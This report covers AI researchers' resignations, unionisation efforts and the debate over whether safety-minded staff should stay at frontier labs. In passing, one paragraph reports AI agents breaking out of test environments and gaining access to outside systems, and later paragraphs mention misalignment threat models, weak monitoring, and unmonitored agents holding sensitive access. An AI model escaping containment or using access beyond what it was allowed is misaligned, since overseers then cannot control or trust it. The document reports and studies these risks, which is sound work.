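Reports in May 2026 that DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionise were premature. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had received a request for union recognition and that "there has been no vote to unionize". Talks about voluntary recognition then went badly. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot had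 not taken place by 1 December.

Winning union recognition might not secure the right to refuse. Steinhorn reports that management argues staff may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. The law partly supports this argument, because a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays but needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. The organisers' main leverage is DeepMind's fear of losing scarce researchers. They told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

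### Who left OpenAI in 2024, and where they went

Most of the prominent people involved in the best-known departures from an AI lab kept working on AGI elsewhere, although those departures are often described as a revolt against it.

| Person | Reason given for leaving | Next move | Refusal of AGI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI approached | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI's effects | Yes, in practice |
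| Ilya Sutskever, May | Wanted to pursue a personally meaningful project | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence | No |
| Jan Leike, May | Said that safety had come second to products | Joined Anthropic | No |
| John Schulman, August | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and technical work | Joined Anthropic | No |
| Miles Brundage, October | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Founded an institute for auditing AI companies | Left lab work, but made no general refusal |

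Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had taken part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. His new company, whose stated goal is superintelligence, raised $1 billion in 2024, according to Fortune. Leike objected to how OpenAI treated safety, and in response went on to do similar research for a competitor.

Sutskever and Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. After the two resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. It also disbanded Brundage's team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He did not think those who left had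 coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

The departures from OpenAI backfired as a way of withholding labour. Most of the people who left were safety researchers, and the company's capabilities work continued without any obvious interruption. That September, it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

The employees who left had more success with OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal exposed the practice, but OpenAI backed down only after a Vox journalist with leaked documents published the terms in May 2024. Altman then apologised, and the company told former employees that it would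 not enforce the ban or take their equity.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop banning criticism, let employees report risks anonymously, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some frontier lab employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter probably helped make the case for such protections, but it was not solely responsible for them, since a bill the governor vetoed in 2024 had contained similar ones. DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism also remained in its contracts for two more years.

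### Jacob Coxon's resignation

More people left publicly in 2026. At least four senior figures quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril". The reasons for leaving varied, and none of these departures had nearly as much impact as Jacob Coxon's on 8 September.

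Coxon's resignation was also much closer to the refusal that campaigners want. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he worked on capabilities, at OpenAI from 2023 and then for four months at Anthropic, and left the industry altogether. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, although he kept equity in OpenAI, according to Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so.

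Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This was a milder appeal than asking them to quit, because they could call for different conditions without leaving.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both still worked at Anthropic, so their posts support Coxon's account of the risk but not his decision to leave.

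Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's 2024 resignation post drew 6.1 million and Sharma's reached about a million in two days. Views don't show how many people read the post or changed their minds, but politicians responded quickly. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he did so that month. The bill had not become law when the magazine Reason reported on it in November.

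It is very hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and gained access to outside systems. Both companies paused some evaluations before he resigned, so he did not cause those pauses. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model to date, and had begun training a much more powerful one on 28 August. It also briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models on the day of Coxon's post. Hours before he posted, an OpenAI vice-president of research had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

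Voters had their own reasons to worry about AI. In a recent poll, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and concerns about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lichtenberg also suggests that the post may have spread partly through luck, since a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, even if it is no better supported than earlier warnings. Even so, the resignation of someone who was giving up money helped focus worries that people already had, and Sanders cited warnings from AI's own builders to support his position.

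As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Coxon's appeal led to a mass departure. Biddle wrote in October of a "wave" of researchers quitting over the dangers of AI, but did not count them or say that they were following Coxon. New York magazine interviewed eight people who had left the leading labs in different years and for different reasons, according to a Chinese account of the interviews, *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (不懂经, 2026). One of them planned to decide not to take part, resign and tell people roughly why, but had no idea what to do after that. Others stayed to press for change. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies.

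## Do careful people do more good inside the labs?

Hubinger and Marks shared Coxon's fears and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Other worried researchers have made the same choice, and their case for staying depends on four claims:

1. The race to build AGI will continue without them.
2. AI will be safer if careful people help to build it.
3. Their work will do more for safety than it does to speed up the race.
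4. Working for the company will not distort their judgement of the risks.

Someone who accepts all four claims has a good reason not to sign a refusal pledge. The claim about the race is close to true for one person acting alone, but much less certain for several hundred acting together. Whether the other three are true depends more on the lab and the job.

### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic justifies its existence in much the same way. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company calls its strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in 2023, adds that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to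 study. Anthropic also concedes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

Amodei argued in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. By the autumn he was calling for a slowdown. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November), he proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, and he wants a law that would bind his competitors too. So he has become more hopeful about slowing the race, but he has not accepted that Anthropic should drop out.

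The weak point in the bet is that Anthropic is part of the race it describes. A strong new competitor gives labs such as OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry, and gives investors another company to fund. Nobody knows how much of the race would have happened without Anthropic.

### Do careful staff make AI safer?

Even some of Anthropic's critics think its people have made a difference. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists several points in its favour: Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These are an outsider's judgements, but they are more believable because they come from someone who wants Anthropic to change course.

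The best outside check on Anthropic's safety work is less encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic released a risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that one of the report's three threat models concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI system could act against people's intentions and do enormous damage. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe to be low as of July. METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public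 evidence suggested.

This is a problem for anyone whose reason for staying at Anthropic is that its careful staff keep its models safe. The models' limited capabilities are only a temporary protection, since the company's own researchers are working to make the models more capable. But METR did not compare Anthropic with a similar lab that had fewer careful people, so the monitoring might be even worse without them.

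Anthropic has also made mistakes that its careful staff failed to prevent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the company's risk report, which has one section on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and another on unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them. But outsiders can discuss these episodes because Anthropic published them. A lab with no safety-minded staff might have made the same mistakes and kept quiet.

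Careful people can also have influence after leaving. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page for frontier-lab employees, warns that their influence "may disappear soon" and gives three examples of people at OpenAI who used theirs. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two examples, Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, left the company. Leung had led OpenAI's governance work and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their time at OpenAI presumably made them more useful afterwards, which is a reason to have worked at a lab but not necessarily to stay.

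### Which jobs speed up the race?

80,000 Hours has become more wary of the labs since 2023. That year, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* called such work an important option with great potential for career growth, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. 80,000 Hours revised the advice in May 2024, and Arden Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned about working for frontier companies.

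The charity's current verdict, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, is "it's complicated". It thinks a job at a frontier lab is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs might be extremely harmful. It tells people to look closely at both the role and the company, and to be willing to leave if they conclude the work does harm. The review draws on three surveys of people the charity regards as experts.

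The answer depends heavily on the role. According to a summary of the review, Koehler (2023) thought that the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up AI, including jobs outside research and engineering. Alignment research is one of the exceptions. Far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, so one more good researcher adds proportionally more to it. Some of that researcher's discoveries will also improve the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, but the gain to safety is at least plausibly larger.

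It is much harder to argue that a pretraining researcher does more good inside a lab. Unless they donate their salary or plan to move into safety or policy later, they have to argue that their lab should stay ahead because it will use its lead well. Whether their choice is justified then depends on what the company's leaders do later, under great pressure.

### Whose judgement survives the job?

People at frontier labs earn a lot and often hold shares that they will lose if they leave too soon. Most of their friends may work there too. 80,000 Hours lists as one drawback of such a job that it might make it harder to think objectively about risks. Even an honest researcher who has given four years to a project will naturally find the arguments for continuing a little more persuasive each year.

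Anthropic's commitment to pause shows how a company's promises can change under competition. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that unilateral commitment with a weaker one, under which it would delay development to deal with a serious danger if it had a significant lead, but not if competitors were close behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

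The argument may well be right. It follows from the claim that the race will continue, which Anthropic believed when it made the first promise. But a lab with a close competitor could use it to justify continuing at almost any level of danger. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's leaders learned something about the race or found the promise too hard to keep, and the leaders themselves might not know. Employees who had joined because of the 2023 commitment were now working under different terms, and leaving would be harder for them than refusing the job would have been.

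Hubinger's public estimate of the risk, however, suggests that his salary has not led him to play it down. Incentives seem to have more effect on what people conclude from such an estimate. Very few professionals outside AI would think it acceptable to go to work as usual given a 10% chance of killing everyone.

### The argument over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA" set off a long public argument about whether worried employees should stay at AI labs or leave. He argued against the view that they should quit even if they work on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. On the same view, worried companies and countries should stop regardless of what they expect their rivals to do.

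According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives would then depend on a fallback, Plan C. The labs that take alignment seriously would build as large a lead as they could. When AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree among themselves to pause and put everything into alignment, then release the result just before less careful companies caught up. Nobody could do this if careful people had already left those labs, or if careful labs had already shut down. Alexander concludes that people should campaign for the pause while keeping Plan C ready, and that SURA makes both less likely to succeed.

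This argument covers more people than the usual defence of safety work. Plan C needs a lead, so it needs good capabilities researchers at the careful labs, who are among the people 80,000 Hours worries about. A refusal pledge would probably also hurt those labs most. Anthropic's employees were much more likely to sign "Pacing the Frontier" than those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If a pledge spread in the same pattern, the company with the most people worried about safety would lose the most people.

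How much this matters depends on how large a lead the careful labs could expect. According to CA23, Anthropic would probably have less than a month to spend on alignment. If that is right, people following Plan C would help run a dangerous race for years to get a few weeks of safety research at the end. Thousands of AI agents might do that research very fast, but people would then be relying on those agents just when they were least sure they could trust them.

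In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander for economic reasons. Precautions such as better monitoring take money and time, which a company has to spare only if it has a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

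Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. He agrees that a global pause may fail and that the fallback matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that even though Plan C would be finished if every careful person left, it doesn't follow that each departure makes things worse. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, although he is unsure.

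He also holds that people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had reached 159 million views by 10 September, but that is weak evidence that the next ten resignations would attract as much attention. Coxon also worked on capabilities, so his departure is little evidence of whether an alignment team could lose people without harming its work.

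Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a moral objection to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues, with only medium confidence, that Plan C amounts to the same thing as open calls for American dominance in AI, despite its gentler tone. In his view, supporters of both reason that AI is dangerous and they are the good guys, so they should build it first.

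Buterin borrows his test from an older essay by Alexander himself, which praised "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate. These work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas violence works equally well for both. A lead in AI is like violence because a reckless lab can use it as easily as a careful one. If every lab that believed in its own goodness followed Plan C, the result would look just like the present race. Some labs may be more careful than others, and it may matter which of them wins, but METR's review suggests that it is hard for an outsider to verify that a lab is careful enough.

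In his reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that he too prefers bargaining. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He denies that people should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He writes that war is evil, but that he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or good arms makers to stop supplying it.

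Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens responds by arming itself to overthrow the government first, promising to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' group or arrest its members too.

Alexander and Pace disagree about what a careful lab resembles. Ukraine's soldiers are defending their country against an invader, and their weapons are unlikely to destroy it by accident, whereas Pace's militia threatens the people it says it will protect. Pace's comparison fits the labs better on that point, since an AI system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it. But Pace imagines a government that can stop both groups, and no such authority controls the AI race. A researcher who resigns can't stop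 the other labs, so Alexander's question of what happens if only the better side gives up still needs an answer.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If other labs don't follow, it resumes training. The lab therefore risks part of its lead, but keeps its people, income and ability to compete.

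A capabilities researcher can copy some of this by stopping for a limited time, moving to alignment, and saying publicly what would make them return. But while rivals can see a company's pause and respond to it, they probably won't notice one researcher's pause unless the researcher is famous. The lab can also give the work to someone else. And resigning is harder to reverse than pausing a training run, because the researcher may not get the job back.

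Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause than to just pause, because a conditional pause would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. This is less of a problem for a conditional pledge among employees if the pledge takes effect once a set number of signatures has been verified.

### Refusing part of the work

Refusing only capabilities work is the easiest compromise to defend. The researcher moves to alignment or to testing models for dangerous abilities, and the lab keeps a careful employee. This removes most of Alexander's worry about losing alignment staff, though the careful lab may still lose some of its lead. Managers have to agree to the move, and a junior engineer has much less power to insist on it than a scientist whom other companies are trying to hire.

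The compromise is weaker if it extends to product work, as Irving's does. A company that pauses training still has to pay its staff, so moving them to products makes sense. But a person who objects to AGI and improves a coding assistant at a lab that is still racing to build it helps to fund the next training run. A researcher who wants to refuse capabilities work in more than name would have to refuse that product work too.

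### Staying with a condition

80,000 Hours tells people to be willing to leave, but anyone can say they are willing, and the claim is hard to test. An employee could make the commitment firmer by writing down, before taking the job, what would make them leave, and giving the note to a friend outside the company. The condition should be an event that both of them could recognise. "If the work becomes too dangerous" is useless, because the employee would have to judge the danger, and their judgement may be distorted, which is what the note is meant to guard against. "If the company weakens its commitment to pause" is much better. Anthropic did this in February 2026, so an employee who had written that condition there in 2023 would have had to leave or explain to the friend why they were staying.

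The promise gets harder to keep over time. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* finds it hard to imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up unvested stock. Careful people will also have a less selfish reason to stay, because the condition will probably be met when the lab is in trouble, which is when they will feel most needed. Some conditions should therefore lead to a smaller step before resignation, such as refusing a particular project or telling the board.

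### Organising inside

Employees can also try to change the lab together, through a union or a group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Alexander made a case for unions in November 2026, which fits his view that careful people should stay. A participant in *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that people who resign lose their bargaining power with the employer, and organising avoids this problem. A credible threat by 200 people to stop work can have more effect than 20 resignations, because managers can still prevent the stoppage.

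Sources disagree about whether staff have enough power to make that threat. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* describes the people who train frontier models as irreplaceable until they automate their own work. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) reports that tech workers' power has already eroded, especially because of AI. Both can be true, since an ordinary software engineer may already be easy to replace while a leading pretraining researcher is not. A union that wanted to slow AGI would therefore need the small group of researchers who have the least financial reason to join.

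Workers who joined a union might not want to slow down. Someone replying to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubted that workers would care about safety as much as management does. Workers have often fought for their own safety on the job, but much less often against harms to strangers, such as pollution from their factory. DeepMind's organisers are an exception, since they object to military work. A union has to bargain for what most of its members want, and even at Anthropic most employees did not sign "Pacing the Frontier". If careful staff are a minority, they might get further with a narrower demand that colleagues could accept without agreeing about the risk of extinction, such as the right of refusal that DeepMind's organisers want.
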